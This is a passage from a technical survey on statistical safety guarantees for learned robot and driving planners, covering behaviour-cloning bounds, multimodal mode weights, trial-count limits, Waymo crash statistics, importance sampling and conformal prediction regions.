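*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) proves what is probably the most relevant theorem for planners with several modes. The expert in the theorem may choose routes at random and may base later actions on earlier ones, like a driver who commits to passing on the left. The paper's main example is a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side.

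Matching the expert in total variation distance would make the problem trivial, but it is unrealistic because the expert's actions usually lie on low-dimensional sets. Some work therefore uses Wasserstein distances instead.

In their framework, the planner doesn't output plain commands. It returns chunks of simple feedback controllers, each of the form

command = u₀ + K × (current state − x₀),

where x₀ is the planned state, u₀ the planned command and K a correction that steers the robot back. This matters when the robot is slightly off the left-hand path. Replaying the plain commands for "left" could then drive it into the obstacle, while the feedback controllers bring it back to the path.

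Their first theorem limits how often the planner strays from the expert. At any given time step, the probability that their states or actions differ by more than ε, under the best pairing of runs, is at most

H × γ(ε) + (c/ε) × (sum over chunks of the average Wasserstein distance between the planner's and the expert's choices).

Here H is the number of chunks, and c depends on how well the feedback controllers stabilise the robot. γ(ε) is the largest change, in total variation, in the planner's distribution over chunks when the observation changes by ε. The c/ε term comes from Markov's inequality, as in the margin bound.

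A planner that always switches from left to right at a sharp line has γ(ε) = 1, which makes the bound useless. Block and colleagues therefore add random noise to the observations, both in training and in use. Near the line, the planner then chooses left or right with gradually changing probabilities. It doesn't average the two paths. The second theorem shows that this removes the need for a continuous planner. Its bound has the form

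constant × [εH(√d + log(1/ε)) + (1/ε²) × (sum of Wasserstein distances)],

where d is the number of state variables and the constant also covers the length of the observation window. A third theorem shows that a diffusion policy can make the Wasserstein part small enough, with a number of demonstrations that grows polynomially in 1/ε.

In these theorems, errors grow in proportion to the number of chunks, not exponentially, even if the expert switches abruptly between routes. But the theorems rely on demanding assumptions. The planner must observe the full state, or images that determine it, and may need a different policy for each chunk of the task. The dynamics must be smooth, and there must be feedback controllers that stabilise the robot around every demonstration. Block and colleagues name contact as an unsolved problem, so the theory does not cover a hand closing on an object. The result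 for diffusion policies also assumes that the network can represent the correct denoising function exactly.

For safety, the bound's numerical values are a bigger obstacle. If the constant were 1, the state had four variables in metres, and a run had 100 chunks, reducing the first part of the second bound to 1% would require an ε of about 7 micrometres. The factor 1/ε² in front of the imitation error would then be about 20 billion. Reducing the first part to one in a million would require an ε below a nanometre. The theorems identify which conditions keep errors under control, but they don't provide a usable violation probability.

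These limits also apply to each time step separately. Adding them up gives a limit for a whole run, but 0.1% per step reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, which makes the limit useless. Block and colleagues have a version for whole trajectories, but it requires a further continuity condition and an expert whose memory is no longer than the observation window. This excludes an expert who committed to going left before the window began.

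The experiments support both design choices. On a simulated quadrotor, a policy trained on one demonstration with feedback controllers and noise did better than one trained on ten demonstrations with neither. In three simulated manipulation tasks with substantial training noise, also adding the noise when running the policy clearly improved performance. These tests measured task performance but did not measure rare violations.

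### Rare routes and changing mode weights

The Wasserstein distance can also be large for a safe planner. Suppose a planner always takes the right-hand route, passing at y = 1. Half of the expert's runs have to move by 2 m to match it, so W is 1 m and the margin bound is 200%. Even a planner that follows both routes perfectly, but splits its runs 51% to 49% between them, has W = 2 cm and a bound of 4%.

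Treating each mode separately avoids this. If the planner chooses mode k with weight w_k, and v_k is the violation probability once it has chosen that mode, then

P(violation) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K.

The margin bound can limit each v_k by comparing the planner with the expert on the same route. Both routes in the example are then safe, whatever their weights.

The formula also shows how an average can hide a dangerous mode. Suppose the gap between the obstacle and a wall is too narrow for the robot. The planner chooses this gap in 0.1% of runs and the robot always hits something, while the other routes are always safe. The violation probability is then 0.1%. If someone changes the lighting or parks a trolley nearby, and the planner starts choosing the gap in half of all runs, the violation probability rises to 50%, although the robot's motion on each route hasn't changed.

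This takes both a multimodal output and a distribution shift. Without the shift, the rate would have stayed at 0.1%. Without the unsafe mode, the change in weights would have been harmless. More generally, if the new weights are a total variation distance η from the old ones, the violation probability rises by at most

η × (largest v_k − smallest v_k).

In the example, η is 49.9% and the difference is 1. But if every v_k is at most 0.1%, the total is also at most 0.1% for any weights. An engineer who can't predict the weights therefore has to make every mode safe, including modes that almost never occur.

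A diffusion model may not learn the correct weights, because close to the left-hand route, the score it learns points in nearly the same direction whether the route has a weight of 10% or 50%. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, explain that the model often learns the correct weights anyway because the modes overlap at higher noise levels, where the score does depend on the weights.

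A sensitivity index measures how strongly the training loss reacts to a wrong mixture weight. The squared error in the weight is at most the loss divided by this index. For two bell curves nine standard deviations apart, this bound is about 2.7 times the loss. Guaranteeing the weight to within 0.1 percentage points would therefore require a loss below about 0.0000004. Engineers also can't measure the loss in this bound directly, because the loss they minimise in training includes an unknown constant.

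In one experiment, Dennehy and colleagues trained a model on encoded images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. The generated images reproduced this share with a relative error of 1%. When the researchers changed the noise schedule so that the sensitivity index fell by a factor of ten, the relative error rose to 31%, but the images looked about as good as before, so inspecting individual samples would not have revealed the problem. The researchers warn that methods for faster sampling may distort the proportions in the same way. This matters for robots because they have little time to compute each action.

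*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) argues, less optimistically, that averaging the loss over noise levels may not fix the insensitivity to weights. The two results are compatible because the outcome depends on how much of the schedule covers noise levels where the modes overlap. Neither shows what happens to a mode with a weight of 0.1%. An error of 0.4 percentage points is small for a weight of 40% but four times the weight of the rare route.

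### Thousands of decisions an hour

A small risk per decision adds up over a run, as in the 100-second example earlier, and robots often work for much longer than that. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a violation, independently of the others. At ten decisions a second, there are 36,000 decisions in an hour, and the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

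Keeping this chance at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million per decision.

Real decisions depend on earlier ones, since a robot that has started to pass on one side usually stays there. Without an assumption about this dependence, the share of hours with a violation could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. A guarantee for single plans therefore needs either an argument about how violations in successive plans are related or a much smaller limit on each plan's violation probability.

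### When the distribution is a known mixture

The violation probability is much easier to bound if the uncertainty follows a Gaussian mixture with known parameters. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2022) uses such mixtures for the future positions of other vehicles, which may go straight or turn. The modes belong to this forecast rather than to the output of the planner, which is an optimisation program with a linear model of the car.

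A chance constraint requires the car to avoid a collision with probability at least 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues give each mode its own limit ε_k, chosen so that

w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_Kε_K = ε.

Within a mode, the position of another vehicle's edge is assumed to follow a single bell curve. The planner can then satisfy the constraint exactly by staying a fixed number of standard deviations from the edge's average position. This number is 3.09 for ε_k = 0.1% and 4.75 for one in a million. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, the distances are 62 cm and 95 cm. The extra 33 cm makes a collision a thousand times less likely because the assumption also sets the shape of the bell curve's tail.

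A trajectory must avoid every vehicle at every step, so Ren and colleagues divide the permitted risk equally among all combinations of vehicle and step. With a total risk of 1%, 20 steps and five vehicles, each combination gets 0.01%, which requires a margin of 74 cm. This division is cautious because it adds up the risks as if no two violations ever happened in the same run.

In practice, the averages and spreads of the modes have to be estimated from samples, so Ren and colleagues widen the distances to allow for error. Suppose the estimated standard deviation is again 20 cm and the limit is 0.1%. At 99.8% confidence per constraint, the distance increases from 62 cm to about 69 cm with 1,000 samples of a mode, and to about 1.4 m with only 20. The car therefore has to keep the greatest distance from the rarest manoeuvres, because their modes have the fewest samples.

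Long forecasts can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. In *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that forecasts of a vehicle's position four seconds ahead varied by up to 28 m. They therefore replan at every step with new forecasts and compare three planners, including a nominal one and a robust one. The nominal planner solves the constrained problem again at each step and may have no solution left. The robust planner tightens the constraints in advance so that a solution will still exist later, provided the forecasts change only within assumed limits.

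The third planner from Ren, Chen and colleagues uses contingency planning, which generally means preparing a separate continuation for each mode, with the same first action for all of them. The car only needs a first move that leaves a safe continuation whether the other vehicle turns or goes straight, rather than a single trajectory that is safe in both cases. They prove that all three planners drive safely under their assumptions, and the contingency planner is less cautious than the nominal one.

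These bounds depend on the mixture being correct. The method for estimated averages and spreads assumes that the mode weights are known exactly and that each sample is labeled with its mode. Suppose the total limit on violation probability is 0.1% and the forecast gives a weight of 0.05% to a pedestrian stepping into the road. A planner that is free to divide the risk among modes could ignore this one and still satisfy the constraint. If pedestrians actually step out in 2% of such situations, the violation probability is at least 2%, which is 20 times the limit.

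Ren and colleagues avoid this failure in their simulations by limiting the violation probability to ε in every mode. The overall probability is then at most ε even if the weights are wrong. But the car must be able to avoid a pedestrian who is very unlikely to step out, so it may often have to slow down. If the forecast leaves out a mode entirely, dividing the risk differently doesn't help.

This is a realistic concern. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, note that forecasting models underestimate jaywalking and red-light violations, because such behaviour is rare and often missing from the training data. They steer a diffusion model towards forecasts in which another road user collides with the car's proposed plan. The planner then minimises

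(1 − w) × (average cost under normal forecasts) + w × (average cost under hostile forecasts),

with a fixed weight w. In simulated scenarios with jaywalkers and a driver running a red light, this made the car safer without making it overly cautious in normal traffic. But w is a setting that the engineers choose, not an estimate of how often people jaywalk, so the method provides no limit on the violation probability.

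## Estimating the violation probability from trials and road miles

Comparing a planner with its expert rarely gives a usable bound on the violation probability. Engineers can instead run the planner many times and count the violations, which requires no model of the expert, the network or the robot's dynamics. However, this takes a great many runs, and the result holds only for conditions like those tested.

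### What a clean test proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a violation. If its violation probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 runs without a violation, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. At one minute per run, 3 million runs take 5.7 years of continuous testing. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if there is one violation and 6.3/n if there are two.

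The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular planner is safe. If the true violation probability is above the limit, at most 5% of tests of this length will show no violations.

A clean test can easily miss a rare mode. If the planner chooses a route in 0.1% of runs, the chance that this route never appears in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Even 3,000 runs miss it 5% of the time. Since the total violation probability is the sum of w_k v_k over the modes, a clean test limits the violation probability within mode k only to

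v_k ≤ 3/(n × w_k).

For w_k = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the limit on v_k is 1, so the robot might collide every time it takes this route, as in the narrow gap of the last section. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take 3 million ordinary runs. If engineers can force the planner to take the rare route, 3,000 runs are enough. Forcing the route is easy with a Gaussian mixture, but with a diffusion policy they first have to find noise samples that lead to it.

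### Many samples from one scene

Drawing a plan from a network takes much less time than driving a robot, so we can give the planner one camera image and draw a million plans. If none of them hits anything, at most about 3 in a million plans for that image do, but we learn nothing about other images from this test.

Suppose engineers choose ten scenes at random and draw 100,000 plans in each, and all million plans are safe. If the planner always fails in 10% of scenes, the chance that the test includes none of those scenes is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the planner fails in at most 26% of scenes. Drawing one plan in each of a million different scenes would have been far more informative.

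Real robot trials may also be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or one continuous session, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. A thousand runs in one laboratory on one afternoon may therefore give much less evidence about the violation probability than a thousand independent runs.

### Bounds from a few dozen robot trials

Most published tests of learned policies are far smaller. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) computes the best possible lower bound on a policy's success rate, at a chosen confidence level, from the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. The method doesn't use a simulator, so simulation error can't affect the result.

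One test used a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, trained on demonstrations with no other objects on the table. When the testers added objects that weren't red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which implies a success rate of at least 64.1% at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, and the lower bound fell to 3.5%.

In simulation, changing the colours of objects and backgrounds made the policies much worse at two of five tasks and did little harm in the other three. Vincent and colleagues saw no clear reason for the difference, so they recommend testing directly in the new conditions. Each bound holds only for the environment its trials came from.

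The same method gives an upper bound when engineers count violations instead of successes. Fifty runs without a collision would show only that the collision probability is below about 6%. Measuring the smallest clearance in each run gives more detail, but doesn't help with rare events unless engineers assume something about the shape of the clearance distribution. The standard bound on a whole distribution adds √(3/(2n)) to every observed share, where n is the number of runs. This is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 runs, whereas counting collisions in the same runs gives a limit of 0.3% if there were none.

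Small tests are also weak evidence that one policy is better than another. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is really better is about 89%. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, it would be above 99.9%.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

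These bounds require engineers to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a planner collides in 1% of runs. It has only a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a collision, but engineers who restart the count after every collision will eventually get such a series. They could then wrongly report a violation probability below 1%.

A sequential test lets engineers check the results after every run. To show that the violation probability is below 1%, they can choose a much lower rate for comparison, such as 0.1%, and start with a score of 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. They approve the planner once the score reaches 20. If a planner violates a constraint in 1% of runs or more, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A planner without violations passes after 332 runs, and each violation adds about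 250 more.

Sequential tests save the most effort when the difference between policies is large. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing imitation-learned policies. It used 10 to 50 trials and needed up to 32% fewer than other equally reliable tests. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies sequentially and can use simulation results as a starting point for the hardware trials. Its statistical guarantee applies to the ranking, so even the top-ranked policy may be unsafe.

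A test that can stop early is still bound by the 3/n rule. To keep the chance of approving a planner with a 1% violation probability at or below 5%, any test must include at least 299 runs without a violation before approval.

### Combining real and simulated trials

A simulator can provide thousands of extra runs, but its results may be wrong. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some scenes both ways. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a policy's average real score as

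(average simulated score over all scenes) + (average of real score − simulated score over the paired scenes).

The output is a confidence interval for the average real score. It is valid even if the simulator is poor, because the second term measures the simulator's error. But a poor simulator makes the differences vary more, so the interval stays wide.

Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy trained to pick up a tomato on other objects. They tested 60 objects both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulation results reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which cut the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. For a version of π0 with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. In another test, the correlation was close to zero, and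 simulation did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

The gain disappears when violations are rare. If the real robot fails in 0.1% of scenes and the simulator never does, there is a 94% chance that 60 paired scenes won't show the difference. A method that stays valid however wrong the simulator is must allow for this, so after n real runs without a violation, its upper limit on the violation probability can't be below about 3/n. Getting below that requires assuming something about the simulator's accuracy.

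### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling is the main way to estimate tiny probabilities in a simulator that engineers trust. They need the probability density p(x) of whatever varies between runs, such as gusts, sensor errors or the positions of other cars. They then draw x from a different density q(x), under which failures are common, and correct for the change:

estimated violation probability = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs with a violation).

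Suppose the robot passes on the right, 0.5 m from the obstacle's edge, and its sideways deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. About 3 runs in 10 million hit the obstacle. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 350 million ordinary simulated runs. If engineers instead centre the deviations on the obstacle's edge, half the runs collide, and each collision is given a weight of less than 4 millionths to correct for the shift. About 570 runs then give the same precision.

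If there is also a wall 45 cm from the robot's path on the other side, the robot hits it in about 3.4 runs per million, which makes the total violation probability 13 times the estimate. The estimate stays at 3 in 10 million because runs that start with a push towards the obstacle practically never reach the wall, and its calculated error still looks small. Pushing half the runs towards each side would correct the estimate, but engineers would have to know that the wall matters. Similarly, a q(x) built from failures on a planner's right-hand route can miss every failure on its left-hand route.

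The dependence on known failures is hard to avoid. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling methods need many examples of failures to learn where failures lie. The estimate may therefore omit any failure mode missing from these examples. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) searches for failures using a surrogate model, an approximation that takes little compute and helps choose which simulations to run next.

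Long runs add another difficulty because the correction is a product over all the steps. If the square of the correction factor averages 1.1 at each step, and the steps are independent, the square of the product averages about 14,000 after 100 steps. A few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore adapts the disturbances to the system's current state. On four simulated systems, this gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

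A finite-sample guarantee, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), bounds the error from using a finite number of samples, but not errors in the simulator or in p(x). If the real standard deviation in the example is 12 cm instead of 10 cm, the probability of hitting the obstacle is about 54 times the estimate. Engineers know the distribution of a diffusion policy's noise exactly, since they chose it, but they have to estimate how often each kind of scene occurs.

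### Searching for failures

Engineers who only want to find faults can use falsification, in which an optimiser varies the simulated conditions within an allowed range until the planner fails. They can then study the failure and try to reproduce it on the real robot. Falsification does not produce a violation probability. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that it aims to find a single failure or failure mode, so it doesn't reveal how failures are distributed.

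*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to generate many different failures. On five test problems, this approach matched the distribution of failures better than the methods it was compared with and found more varied failures.

A failure found in simulation may come from unrealistic images or physics and never occur on the real robot, and the real robot may fail in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if nobody knows how much of the search range it covered.

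### How many miles would be enough?

The best-known use of the 3/n calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing a lower rate at 95% confidence would take 3/(1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

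Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a rate and to show an improvement over human drivers:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
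| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers could not demonstrate the safety of their cars through test driving alone before releasing them. This is still true for deaths, but the evidence now exists for injuries, largely because Waymo collected it while carrying passengers.

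### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less common.

For this comparison, Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

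The results were broadly similar in an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The study also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures.

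This is strong evidence that the whole system, including perception, planning and remote assistance, had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on these streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show how the cars compare with an attentive driver. Waymo also acknowledges that there aren't enough miles to compare deaths.

The average also hides large differences between situations. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human rate, but this was based on just two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

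There is much less evidence for unusual conditions. If 1 mile in 10,000 runs past a closed lane, Waymo's record would include about 27,000 such miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 110 injury crashes per million miles, 29 times the average human rate. Nobody can do this calculation for most conditions, because the mileage is missing. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't know how far the cars had driven in the dark.

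Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. It provides no evidence about the driverless freeway trips that California's DMV stopped in November 2026. Waymo's cities also get little or no snow, so the record puts no limit on the crash rate in a snowstorm. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

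### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. It assesses each new release separately before deploying it. The pooled rate measures how safe the service has been so far, but it can hide a recent change. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the next 10 million miles would contain about 13 instead of 7, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

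Strictly speaking, an updated planner starts with no runs at all, since the 3/n rule requires every run to come from the same planner. This also applies when engineers fix a fault that the test revealed. Keeping the old evidence requires a comparison between the versions:

P(new version violates) ≤ P(old version violates) + P(the two versions behave differently in a run).

Engineers can estimate the last term by running both versions in the same simulated scenes. If 100,000 scenes show no difference, the upper limit on this term is 3 in 100,000. That is 30 times the one-in-a-million limit that 3 million clean runs might have established for the old version. The term also includes harmless differences, so engineers would have to show which differences are too small to matter. The simulated scenes must also include the conditions in which the new version behaves worse, which may be ones that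 nobody has recorded.

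## Conformal prediction and its dependence on matching conditions

The trials in the last section were used only to count violations, so a run that ends safely adds little information. Conformal prediction gets more from each run by measuring how wrong the predictions were and using the recorded errors to set a distance that the planner must keep. It works with any prediction model, even a poor one, and doesn't assume that errors follow a particular distribution. But it requires new runs to take place under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

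### From recorded errors to a safety distance

Suppose a model forecasts the path of a person walking towards the robot. Engineers take 99 recorded encounters that they did not use to train the model. They score each encounter by the largest distance between the forecast and the real path at any step. They then use the 95th smallest score, say 40 cm, as a radius. In a new encounter, the planner draws a circle of this radius around each predicted position and looks for a path that avoids all the circles.

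The new encounter will have a score too, though nobody knows it yet. If all 100 scores arise under the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the radius if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. With n runs and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the score with rank

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

This rank must not exceed n. *Safe-Ballbot*, a 2026 paper on a robot that balances on a ball, therefore requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). Coverage of 95% needs at least 19 runs, 99.9% needs 999, and a miss rate of one in a million needs 999,999. With the minimum number of runs, the radius is the largest recorded error. Establishing a very small violation probability therefore takes about as many runs as it does with plain trials.

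If the planner keeps the robot outside the circles, a collision can happen only when the person leaves them, so the violation probability is at most 5%. It may be far lower, because the person can also leave the circles by walking away from the robot.

The score can also measure errors in predicting the robot's own motion. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the motion that a diffusion planner's proposal would produce, then calibrates a tube around that prediction. For a vehicle with a trailer, a small uncertainty about orientation can greatly enlarge the area the trailer may sweep, even on a nearly straight path.

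*JEPA-Shield* also uses the largest error of each run as its score. If engineers calibrated each step separately at 95%, the person might leave the region at some step in far more than 5% of runs. They could instead divide the permitted 5% miss rate among the steps, but with 20 steps, each would get 0.25% and the minimum number of runs would rise from 19 to 399.

### What the 95% averages over

The rank argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent runs from one distribution satisfy this. The assumption fails if something sets the new run apart, for example if it is the first one at night.

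Even when the assumption holds, the 95% coverage rate is an average over situations. If 5% of encounters involve running children, the circles could contain every adult's path and no child's. Similarly, a hospital robot calibrated this way could still hit the half-open glass door every time.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they normally calibrate once and use the same radius for every later run. If their set contains few large errors, the coverage will be lower. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for the coverage that one fixed set provides. This coverage follows a beta distribution. With the 99 runs above, it has about a 2.5% chance of being below 90%, and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

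### A planner built on conformal regions

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) combines these regions with receding-horizon planning. A neural network forecasts pedestrians' positions. Before deployment, the researchers compute a radius for each pair of current and future steps, dividing the permitted failure probability δ by the number of steps T. During deployment, the network makes a new forecast at each step, and the planner keeps every planned position at least the required safety distance outside the circles with these radii around the forecast positions.

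They prove that the whole run is free of violations with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Because the robot replans after every action, the proof needs only the circles for the next step. It has three conditions:

- The pedestrians in use follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- The robot's motion does not affect how they walk.
- The optimisation problem has a solution at every step.

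Lindemann and colleagues first tested the regions in ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid each other, with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration runs, 20 steps and δ = 5%. The pedestrians stayed inside the regions forecast at the start in 498 of 500 test runs. This rate of 99.6% is well above the guaranteed 95%, probably because dividing δ among the steps makes the regions larger than necessary. Replanning lowered the average cost of the robot's path to 367, from 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end.

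In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers divided δ by only 30 because they had limited calibration data. By their own argument, this lowers the guarantee over 60 steps from 95% to 90%. They also let the planner relax the constraint when it would otherwise have had no solution. Without relying on the theorem, one violation in 100 runs gives an upper limit of about 4.7% on the violation rate.

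### Regions for several modes

Suppose an approaching person is equally likely to pass at y = −1 m or y = +1 m, give or take 20 cm. A model that predicts the average position will forecast y = 0. Its errors then lie between 0.8 and 1.2 m, so the 95% radius is close to 1.2 m and the region covers everything from −1.2 to 1.2 m. If the robot must stay half a metre away from the region and the walls confine it to between −1.5 and 1.5 m, it has no safe path. Two separate regions, from −1.2 to −0.8 m and from 0.8 to 1.2 m, would leave the middle open, and a robot at y = 0 would be 0.8 m from both.

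One way to get separate regions is to estimate the probability density of the outcomes and give unlikely outcomes a high score. The region then consists of all positions whose density is above a threshold, and it can have several parts. But these parts can have irregular outlines, which are hard for a planner to handle in real time.

In *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) replace the irregular outlines with simple ones. They split the calibration data in two. From the first half, they estimate the density of the errors, group the dense areas into clusters and fit the smallest polygon, ellipse or rectangle around each cluster. The score of an outcome depends on the shape that fits it best. They then use the second half to determine how much to enlarge or shrink the shapes. The coverage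 guarantee holds even if the clustering is poor, because the clustering doesn't use the second half.

In one test, a simulated car reached an intersection and went straight, left or right with equal probability. The forecasting model extrapolated only from the car's current speed and rate of turn. At a target coverage of 90%, the polygons for the car's position five seconds later had a total area 68.9% smaller than a single circle, compared with 66.9% smaller for ellipses and 59.4% for rectangles. Average coverage was close to the target. For forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude and pitch, the regions were 31.7 to 60.9% smaller. For several time steps at once, the car's regions were 68.17% smaller than those of an earlier conformal method. These regions took 28 seconds to compute in advance, but checking points against them took only 8 milliseconds.

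The shapes come from errors pooled over all situations, so they don't adapt to a particular one. If a car is already in a left-turn lane, the region still includes the shapes for going straight and turning right. Building regions around the forecasting model's own modes might be better. In *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving*, Chen, Bhadani and Head (2024) calibrate an interval around each predicted trajectory. They warn against relying on the model's ranking of these trajectories, since the top-ranked one is not always closest to the actual trajectory.

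*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a single box with two ways of building a union of regions, one per mode. All three reached about 90% coverage on recorded pedestrian and vehicle trajectories. On the scenes where the paper's own union helped, its volume was 2 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than the single box's. The volume has 24 dimensions, and the typical reduction in each was a factor of two to three. The other union was much smaller on one of the pedestrian scenes, so no method was best everywhere. In *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) train the prediction model and the shape of its region together to make the region as small as possible. Convex shapes waste free space around obstacles that curve inwards, as *SCORE* (2026) points out in work on flying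 robots.

*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), a paper on medical images, describes a simpler construction for generators such as diffusion models. Engineers draw several samples and put a ball of the same calibrated radius around each. If the generator has lost a mode that occurs in half of all runs, calibration reveals the loss because the radius has to grow until the balls reach that mode. If the lost mode occurs in only 2% of runs, the balls can stay small, because a region with 95% coverage may leave out any mode that occurs in less than 5% of runs, such as a pedestrian unexpectedly stepping into the road.

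### What a shift does to coverage

If the old and new distributions of scores are a total variation distance of ε apart, then

coverage after the shift ≥ coverage before the shift − ε.

A shift of 0.05 can thus reduce 95% coverage to 90%. To be sure of 95% after the shift, engineers would need 100% before it, and no finite set of calibration runs can establish that. A slightly smaller shift leaves some room. For a permitted miss rate α, they need at least

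1/(α − ε) − 1

calibration runs. With α = 5%, this is 19 runs without a shift, 99 for a shift of 0.04 and 999 for a shift of 0.049. The radius also grows, since with the minimum number of runs it equals the largest error recorded.

Researchers have developed three kinds of conformal prediction for shifted conditions, and each needs different additional knowledge.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs took place at night, but half of the robot's future runs will. Each night run then gets a weight of 5 and each day run a weight of 0.56. Engineers must know or estimate these weights, and the distribution of errors within each kind of situation must stay the same. If the calibration data contains no night runs, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

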